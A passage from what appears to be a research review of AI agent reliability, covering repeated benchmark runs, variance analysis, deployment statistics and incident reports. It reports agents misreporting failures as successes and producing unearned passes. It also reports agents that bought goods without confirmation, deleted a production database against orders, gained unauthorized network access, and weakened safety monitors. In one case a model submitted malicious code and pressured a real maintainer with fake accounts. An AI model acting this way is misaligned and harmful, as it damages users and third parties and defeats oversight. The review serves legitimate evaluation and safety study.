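*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Five models attempted the same 50 tasks five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, with grades that varied between runs on 18% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least consistent, at 46%, and three newer models fell between 28% and 40%.

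They then applied the same test to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a computer terminal and can only pass or fail. Three models appear in both sets.

| Model | Tasks with mixed results, Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with mixed results, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 27% |

After Anthropic's update, Opus appeared less steady on the first benchmark but steadier on the second. The samples are small, and the Terminal-Bench runs come from public leaderboard entries whose scaffolds may differ. Even so, a buyer should not assume that a model's steadiness on one kind of work will carry over to another.

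Over a larger set of 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues attribute 78% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores to differences between tasks and 22% to differences between runs of the same task. Most of the run-to-run variance came from a few tasks. On the median task, the standard deviation across runs was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, while on tasks with mixed results it was 0.350. Sonnet passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once and 12 of those every time.

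This agrees with METR's repeated runs, in which agents also tended to fail on the same tasks. But two rounds of runs with the same model and settings found different rates of inconsistency. In the first, 25% of the 87 tasks had mixed results, so a random 50 of them should have included about 13 such tasks. The second round covered 50 of the tasks and found 23 (46%). Five runs per task can therefore be misleading about how consistent an agent is.

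Selecting a good run also misrepresents an agent's reliability. On tasks with mixed results, every model's average score over the repeats was lower than the recorded result when that result was a pass, and higher when it was a failure. These differences nearly cancelled out across all tasks, so the benchmark's average was about right even though many individual results would not hold up in repeat runs. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 recorded passes were on tasks that the same agent also failed at least once in five runs.

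#### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of repeated runs. Its 100 tasks imitate everyday requests to a personal assistant, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The agent typically has to search nearly 200 files, some of them out of date, and passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. The December revision tests each combination of model, scaffold and reasoning setting three times on every task. It covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts, up from 12 models and 53,100 attempts in the November preprint.

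Overall, 42.9% of attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of attempts. At least one of its three attempts passed in 75.1% of cases, and all three passed in 48.8%. If it had the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, at least one attempt would have passed in 95% of cases, and all three in 24%.

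These figures allow the variance in outcomes to be split into differences between cases and differences between repeated runs. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, three independent attempts give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), so the average run-to-run variance is a third of the share of mixed cases. For GPT-6 Astra, that share is 75.1% − 48.8%, or 26.3%, which gives a run-to-run variance of 0.088 out of a total of 0.234. About 37% of the variance comes from repeating the same attempt, and 63% from differences between tasks, or between scaffolds and reasoning settings. If GPT-6 Astra retried its failed attempts once, about 23% would succeed.

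The true share due to the agent's own inconsistency is probably smaller. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that a judge graded each run only once, so some of the variation may come from the judge. For 90 of the tasks, the judge was another language model, which agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of a sample of individual requirements. An error on one requirement can turn a pass into a failure.

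### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two agents of equal accuracy can fail very differently, so reliability has to be measured separately from accuracy. An operator can put guardrails around an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability ensures reliability only in the limit of perfect accuracy, where an agent is also perfectly consistent and can correctly claim to be certain. Current agents are far from that limit on realistic work, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

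The reply is right about equal accuracy but understates the effect of capability. Consistency improves well before accuracy reaches 100%, since an agent that solves 95% of its tasks must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81. Real models show the same tendency on ShellBench. The last column of the table below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of passes after which two further attempts would also pass.

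| Model | One attempt passes | All three pass | Two more passes after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

Stronger models are much more likely to repeat their successes. Outcome consistency doesn't show this because it counts repeated failure as much as repeated success. GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.65 on outcome consistency, and ShellBench's published rates imply a score between 0.59 and 0.75 for GPT-6 Luna. Luna, the weaker model, may well score as more consistent, although it passes all three attempts less than a fifth as often as Astra. Pass^k is the better measure for customer-facing work.

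Newer releases aren't always more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra passed all three attempts 46.7% of the time, slightly less often than the older GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's single-attempt pass rate depended heavily on its reasoning setting, rising from 50.5% at the lowest setting to 66.4% at the highest, where it led all 19 models. An operator who moved to the newer model but kept a low setting could get less reliable work.

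High accuracy also doesn't help anyone find the failures that remain. An agent that fails one task in twenty may be just as confident about that task as about the other nineteen.

### Whether an agent knows that it has failed

Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is measured as the probability that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is how closely the agent's confidence matches its actual success rate. An agent that says "70%" after every task and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check.

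Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but showed no noticeable improvement on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Calibration and discrimination both declined modestly on harder GAIA tasks, though models differed considerably. Agents' confidence is therefore a somewhat worse guide on harder tasks, where operators need it most.

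If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so will appear overconfident. When the researchers removed the 24 airline tasks with errors, predictability improved for nearly every agent, with the largest gain in calibration. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent's results can be just as consistent when the key is wrong as when it is right.

The agents gave these confidence ratings after finishing each task. An operator could use them to decide which completed work to review, but they don't show whether an agent could have picked out the same tasks before starting.

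Sediqin and colleagues looked at what agents report without being asked for a rating. They ran each benchmark's grader again on the saved output and compared the result with the agent's closing message. On Terminal-Bench, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes was 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31% for its successor GPT-6.1 Sol. It was 47% for Claude Opus 5 and 25% for Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement between the Claude models could be due to chance, but the one between the GPT models is clearer. Reporting thus seems to have become more accurate from one generation to the next, even though stability has not consistently improved. Still, Opus 5.5 described a quarter of its failures as successes. (A false report doesn't show that the agent knew it was false.)

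A pass can also be stable but unearned, and repeated runs alone would not expose an agent that writes down the right answer without doing the work. Sediqin and colleagues counted a pass as earned only if the run had computed the answer or found it in something it had read. On Agents' Last Exam, they judged 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes unearned, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. Most of the unearned answers matched the reference but appeared nowhere in the run's computations or inputs. When the researchers also required stability, an honest report and a confirmed grade, 23% of passes on this benchmark and 42% on Terminal-Bench met all four requirements.

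### Failures that models share

Some failures depend on a single task requirement and occur across very different models. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the user wants one dinner recommendation and the names of the files used to settle budget and timing. The 19 models made 846 attempts, of which 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the required files. An operator would not know to look for this problem from the task's length or the model's overall score, but someone who had read a few failed runs could check for it in seconds.

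*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) isolated a failure of this kind by experiment. Its 97 tasks follow Lean Six Sigma, a method for improving industrial processes. Each analysis in the method depends on an earlier check. For example, an engineer should not analyse measurements from an instrument that is too imprecise. At 40 points in these workflows, the benchmark pairs data for which the agent should continue with data for which it should stop or change course. The two versions occur at the same point in the workflow and differ only in their data, so the amount of work before the decision cannot explain a difference in the results.

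The 13 models took the right action in 92% of cases where they should have continued and in 19% of cases where they should not. An agent that always continued would score 100% and 0%. Differences between models were small by comparison, with scores in cases where they should not have continued ranging from 10% to 25%. Eighteen tasks required the agent to switch to a different analysis, and ten of the models succeeded on none of them on their first attempt.

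If attempts are independent, rerunning the agents would fix at most about 19% of such errors, because the chance that a second attempt corrects a failure cannot exceed the average success rate. The agents also often had the evidence they needed. In 272 of the cases where they should not have continued, they correctly reported the result of the check, but in 201 of those they still took the wrong route.

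The scoring counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent doesn't use the result. Experts who reviewed the written reports of 11 models estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of these decisions (interval 31% to 61%). This suggests agents sometimes ran a forbidden analysis without basing their conclusions on it.

Part of the problem was that the agents had not been told they could stop. When Peng and colleagues added an instruction saying so, the top-ranked model's success on decisions where it should not continue rose from 23% to 79%, a far larger difference than any between the models under the original instruction. But it also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its success on those decisions fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% without that drop. The other models improved less or not at all, and 12 of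 the 13 models still made the wrong choice more than half the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

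## Statistical analyses of what explains success and failure

An agent's average score mixes two things: how good the agent is and how hard its tasks happened to be. Item response theory separates them. Psychologists developed it for exams, and researchers now fit it to tables showing which agents solved which tasks. Every agent gets an ability θ, every task gets a difficulty b, and the agent solves the task with probability

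p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Difficulty here is estimated from observed failures, not from human time or the number of steps. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. Making a task one logit harder therefore lowers the chance of success exactly as much as using an agent one logit weaker. The table shows a hypothetical agent with an ability of 1.

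| Task difficulty (b) | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 4 | −3 | 5% | 0.05 |

An agent's outcome is least certain on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. The variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), is also the slope of the curve, so a slightly better agent improves most on those tasks and hardly at all on very easy or very hard ones.

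Only repeated runs can show whether an agent's results vary. As with METR's time horizon, a fitted probability of one half doesn't prove that they do.

### How much of ability comes from the model

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted this kind of statistical model to two public leaderboards. The data cover 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified, each with one result for each of 500 tasks, and 143 entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, most with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Bulut divided each entry's ability into a part for the AI model, a part for the scaffold and a remainder specific to the pair. The table shows how much each part contributes to the differences in ability between entries, with 95% intervals where Bulut gives them.

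| Entries | Model | Scaffold | Particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench, all | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench, overlapping | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the analysis can barely separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row has wide intervals because it uses only the 35 entries in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlap. Terminal-Bench has far more overlap, so its results are more reliable.

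These percentages describe differences in ability between agents and leave out the tasks, so they don't mean that the model explains 81% or 88% of successes and failures. The model's share also includes the effects of its training methods and age as well as its size, so size alone can't explain more than that share and may explain much less. Truong and colleagues had estimated ability from training compute, but Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues note in *Agent Psychometrics* (2026) that training compute is unavailable for many models.

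Knowing which model an agent uses helps a buyer estimate how often it will fail. For a model and scaffold that each appeared in Bulut's data but never together, the predicted pass rate was off by 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Averaging the same model's results in other scaffolds did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points. One exception is GPT-4o, which scored only 26% in a scaffold from the company EPAM, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in the same EPAM scaffold.

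By contrast, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that models and scaffolds contributed about equally to differences in success across 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The scaffold estimate is very rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. It is probably also too high, because most benchmarks compared a general-purpose scaffold with a specialized one. The models were also closer in ability than Bulut's.

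Hardy and colleagues measured how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of whole agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the score of its model rankings by at most 0.10, because more tasks don't show how the models would perform in other scaffolds.

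The model's share can fall to zero if the scaffold makes all the important decisions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and has to retry failed requests, fetch every page and remove duplicates. In the original setup, the scaffold did all of this, and the scoring checked the form of the submission but not the records. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model got 96.8.

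Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the model and compared its records with the correct ones. Scores for eight models now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B. The last two differ tenfold in size but had also tied in the original setup. Neither change alone was enough to separate the models. On τ-bench, which does check outcomes, switching among its four scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267.

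The percentage of ability attributable to the model depends on which agents are compared and on how much work the scaffold leaves to the model.

### Tasks differ more than agents do

Bulut doesn't report how widely task difficulty varies, but Hardy and colleagues estimated it together with the differences between agents. The table gives standard deviations in logits.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
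|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of tasks within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25–2.58 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06–1.74 |
| Model's particular effect on a task | 0.88 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Scaffold's particular effect on a task | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task. Its chance would be 92% on a task one standard deviation easier and 8% on a task one standard deviation harder. On the original task, replacing the agent's model with one that is a standard deviation better would raise the chance to 69%, and using one that is a standard deviation worse would lower it to 31%.

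Squaring the standard deviations gives a variance of 5.8 for task difficulty and 0.6 for models. Adding the other terms that affect an agent's overall performance on a benchmark, including the scaffold and its combination with the model, brings the variance between agents to about 2.4, which is still less than half the variance between tasks.

The gap between task and model effects narrows when the models vary more widely. Bulut's model effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 on Terminal-Bench and 2.3 among the overlapping SWE-bench entries, which include models as old as GPT-4o. Across such a range, the choice of model may matter about as much as the choice of task. It will matter less to a buyer choosing only among recent, strong models.

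The last two rows of the table show how much a task's difficulty depends on the model or scaffold. Their combined variance is 1.8, about a quarter of the variation between tasks. The other three quarters is common to all agents. The agent-specific part may be larger, because most agents had only one run per task, which is too few to separate chance from a weakness specific to one combination of model and scaffold.

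Ge and colleagues' forecasts allow a more direct comparison of agents and tasks. The researchers score each forecast by its AUC, which is discrimination calculated for an outside forecast instead of the agent's own confidence. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information used in the forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
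| The task's average success rate with other agents | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The task's difficulty and the agent's estimated ability | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The comparison is approximate because the first row comes from forecasts for new tasks and the other two from forecasts for new agents. But the gap is large, with the task predicting failure better than the agent. The agent's average still helps, mainly by showing how many failures to expect, but it can't show which tasks are risky. Bulut likewise found that, within a single leaderboard entry, a forecast using both ability and difficulty had an AUC of 0.92, no better than one based only on how often other agents solved each task.

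### Forecasting from a task's description

A deployed agent may get a task that no agent has tried, so there is often no record of how other agents did on it. Ge and colleagues therefore tried to predict difficulty from the task itself. They first estimated the difficulty of tasks that agents had already attempted. A language model then rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy the result is to verify. They fitted a linear regression to predict difficulty from these ratings and tested its predictions on held-out tasks.

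The table gives the AUC on four coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and GSO tasks require agents to make programs run faster.

| Information used in the forecast | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average only | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Plus the task description | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Plus the code, tests and a correct solution | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
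| Difficulty estimated from actual results | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The last row is a ceiling because its difficulty estimates use the results that the forecasts in the other rows are meant to predict. Forecasts using all the task information closed a little over half of the gap to that ceiling on SWE-bench Verified and about a third on the other benchmarks. The task features therefore improve the forecasts but miss much of what makes a task hard for agents.

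A deployer would usually not have the correct solution. Removing it from the ratings made little difference on three benchmarks but lowered the AUC on GSO from 0.77 to 0.73. Simpler labels are even weaker predictors. In Bulut's analysis, the software project a SWE-bench task came from explained only 7% of the variance in difficulty.

Forecasts also got worse on unfamiliar kinds of work. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth, the best AUC was 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO. Predicting from the model's average alone gave 0.57 and 0.64. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate, to be refined once real results are available. A company that starts using agents for a new type of job similarly has little or no data on how they perform at it.

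### Human time in METR's data

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form as item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty estimated from agents' failures. Nguyen and Fithian judge human time as a measure of difficulty against a reference line where signal equals noise, meaning that human time accounts for half of the variance in difficulty. Human time is a strong predictor by that test across METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

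Because of that flat stretch, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had considered letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time. METR called the effect unclear but thought it relatively unlikely to move results outside the existing confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's for the strongest models, but their estimates for six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes differ substantially, and some fall outside METR's intervals. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 applies the original method to a larger set of tasks, so human time remains its only measure of difficulty.

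METR's horizons are more dependable for comparing agents than for sorting tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, once rescaled, match the horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), even though their method allows tasks of equal human length to differ in difficulty. METR's plot may therefore mostly track agents' general ability on these tasks. An operator can trust the ranking of agents and still badly mispredict which two-hour tasks will fail.

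### What repeated runs add to human time

Only 17% of METR's sets of repeated runs had mixed results, compared with about 40% expected based only on how long the tasks take humans. In the other 83%, the runs all succeeded or all failed.

The share of sets with mixed results gives a rough estimate of the run-to-run variance. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), and six independent runs have mixed results with probability 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶, which is between 3.9 and 6 times that variance. If every set had six runs, mixed results in 17% of them would mean an average variance of 0.03 to 0.04, while the 40% that the curve predicts would mean 0.07 to 0.10. So if we know only the agent and the human time, perhaps half of the variation that looks like chance is repeatable.

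Zhao found no clear sign of technical faults shared by runs launched together, which could have explained some of the agreement. The estimated extra correlation between such runs was 0.01 in METR's older data and −0.04 in the newer data, and both intervals included zero. The test would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.1, so it rules out only a large effect.

Similarly, if we apply Merlet Echavarría's factor of about 2.3, requiring four successes in a row would shorten a two-hour horizon to about 50 minutes.

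That figure lies between two extremes. If the agent either always solved or always failed each task, requiring four successes would not shorten the horizon. If all tasks that take humans the same time carried the same risk of failure, a 50% chance of four successes would require an 84% chance of success on a single run. On METR's curve with the slope of 0.6 used as an example earlier, the horizon would then fall from two hours to about 18 minutes. The same curve gives a 68% chance of success on a single run at 50 minutes. Four independent runs with that chance would all succeed only 21% of the time, but in METR's data all four succeed half the time.

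Both results mean that much of the failure that human time doesn't explain is tied to particular tasks. They don't show whether those tasks are hard for every agent or only for the one attempting them. Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model allows for both, because an agent's ability and a task's general difficulty don't fully predict how the agent will do on the task.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) provides a check with newer models and compares the tasks each one fails. Eleven agents each attempted 250 tasks four times, finding and repairing security flaws in real software. The last two columns below are estimates that assume independent attempts.

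| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 64% | 67% | 58% |
| Tasks passed all four times | 138 | 132 | 92 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 44 | 66 | 92 |
| Tasks never passed | 68 | 52 | 66 |
| Share of outcome variance between runs | about 20% | about 32% | about 40% |
| Chance that a rerun fixes a failure | about 13% | about 21% | about 23% |

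GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 44 tasks. If it had the same 64% chance of success on every task, it would have had mixed results on about 203. Its four attempts agreed on 82% of tasks, close to the figure for METR's sets. Opus 5.5 had about 50% more mixed results with nearly the same average score, so the split between repeatable and random failure also differs between leading agents.

Most of these repeated failures occurred on tasks that at least one other agent solved. Opus 5.5 solved 33 of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of the 52 that Opus 5.5 never solved. Only 20 of the 250 tasks went unsolved by all eleven agents. Some of the difference may come from safety filters, since an attempt counts as a failure if the model's provider declines the request. Whatever the cause, an operator whose agent keeps failing a task has a better chance of success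 with a different model than with a rerun, and the second model does not need to be larger or have a higher average score.

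## Evidence from deployed agents and incident reports

Designers choose the tasks in a benchmark, but users give a deployed agent whatever they think it can handle. Deployment records therefore show how often agents fail at the jobs they get in practice, though users' judgment about what to delegate biases every success rate.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is one of the few deployment records that give a rate rather than only a count of incidents. It estimates how often the coding agents that OpenAI's own researchers use finish a task without human help. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

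| Delegated work | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

In October, moving to the next band of human time lowered success by 11 percentage points, while the gap between the two kinds of work was 54 points. This comparison makes the kind of work look more important than length partly because the length bands are adjacent and the two kinds of work differ sharply. The published figures also don't break down each kind of work by length, so monitoring jobs may succeed more often partly because they are shorter. Still, an operator knows the kind of work before the run starts and doesn't have to guess how many hours a person would need.

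Success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Under Ord's half-life model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% should become 21%, but agents succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks. Some of the gap may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, which makes a hazard appear to fall. Selective delegation probably adds to the gap, because researchers have little reason to give an agent an eight-hour job that it will probably fail. The long tasks in this record are therefore likely to be easier for agents than long tasks in general.

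The improvement since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Neither explanation is evidence about model size.

The September 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, reports that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. A success rate that counted those runs would hide much of this supervision. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so work that is hard to check is probably underrepresented.

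These are also records of tasks that people wanted done, so they don't include repeated attempts at the same task. They can't show whether agents would fail again on the 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks that they failed to finish unaided in October.

### How operators limit and supervise agents

Many companies give their agents much less freedom than OpenAI's researchers do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with working agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of subtasks in advance.

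The interviewed teams said they limit agents' steps because of the problem's complexity, delays, and the possibility that an agent may plan differently each time. Five teams described correctness failures that grew with task complexity, especially when a system combined different kinds of data. These are practitioners' impressions, but they agree with the benchmark results.

The teams usually tested the most powerful models they could get, and 17 of the 20 used closed models. But a better model did not always improve the whole system. A new model can break prompts and workflows built around the old one, so one team kept an older model running alongside its replacement.

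The interviews took place between April and November 2025, so step limits may have loosened since. Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks. They studied agents that had reached pilot use or production, so the sample leaves out companies that gave up on an agent because it was unreliable.

Step limits also make it hard to measure the effect of run length on failure from production records. If operators stop most agents within ten steps, the records will contain few long unattended runs. Failure could then appear almost unrelated to length, even though operators set the limits because long runs fail.

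Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code, its coding agent, and on individual tool calls that other companies' agents made through its API. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and the product mattered as well as the models' abilities.

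Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, though the increase was smaller. Claude rated the complexity of the tasks, so the ratings aren't measurements of human time or number of steps. This suggests that agents and users both notice more trouble on harder tasks, but an interruption isn't the same as a failure. In a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in others they already had enough help. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

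People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who grant more independence, may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. In Claude Code, experienced users auto-approved actions more often than new users did, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

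Only 0.8% of the 998,481 sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But a task can involve many calls, and if irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, since a coding agent may take none in a day while a customer-service agent takes one in every conversation. An operator therefore needs to count irreversible actions in each kind of job rather than rely on the average.

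### Five incidents and the tasks behind them

Incident reports include details that these totals leave out. In one of the mildest cases, in February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs that a shop could deliver, a search a person could do in a few minutes. Operator bought a dozen without asking him, and the order came to $31.43 with fees.

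OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it made Fowler's purchase without asking. Operator ran on a version of GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Fowler described only one purchase, which isn't enough to tell whether this was a rare lapse or whether Operator would have skipped the confirmation every time.

The second case did more damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It then deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

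Replit's agent deleted live data despite an instruction to leave everything alone. The project had gone on for days, but following that instruction required no skill and no steps. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he found out for himself that he could. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. At the time, the instruction was the only safeguard for the live data. The public accounts describe a single deletion, with no repeated trials under the same conditions.

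*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during evaluations. The models had been told that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected. Breaking into a network takes skill, so a measure of difficulty would probably have ranked these tasks as risky, but it would have missed the actual hazard, which was the internet connection.

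A person could have stopped these runs by noticing the internet connection, but at least one incident went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up there in August. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because most of those agents probably never had the opportunity to fail this way.

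In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions, but only after the agents had acted. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Weakening those safeguards can also hide later failures that they would have flagged.

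The fifth incident, also from July 2026, is the most useful for separating chance from a consistent fault because researchers later repeated it.

### The incident that researchers replayed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks by having agents try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of this challenge across several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters, so this rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

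Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 accounted for most of those cases, with nine in 43 runs. The other 79 runs produced one. If all the models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten cases would be less than one in a thousand. The task was the same for every model, so the choice of model could have distinguished the dangerous agent from the others, but task difficulty could not.

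Mythos 5 was also inconsistent between runs. It failed in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a single test would have shown no failure 79% of the time, and five independent tests would all have shown none 31% of the time. An operator who tried the task a few times before deployment might easily have concluded that the model was safe.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm, although the maintainer it pressured was a real person.

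Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then reconstructed the run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a scaffold periodically summarises the agent's work, and the agent continues from that summary. To the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, the researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real and whether the rules allowed attacking.

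With more evidence in the summary, Mythos 5 more often answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every replay, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. A section headed with an explicit order not to attack stopped it in most replays but not all.

In the original runs, which began at the start of the challenge, Mythos 5 usually stayed within bounds, but in replays from the moment before the malicious submission, it almost always went ahead. Much of the randomness therefore seems to have come earlier in the run, when the agent either settled on this plan or didn't. After that, the failure was close to deterministic. A forecast based on the task alone could only have put the chance of an attack at about one in five, while someone who read the agent's plan just before the submission could have predicted the attack.

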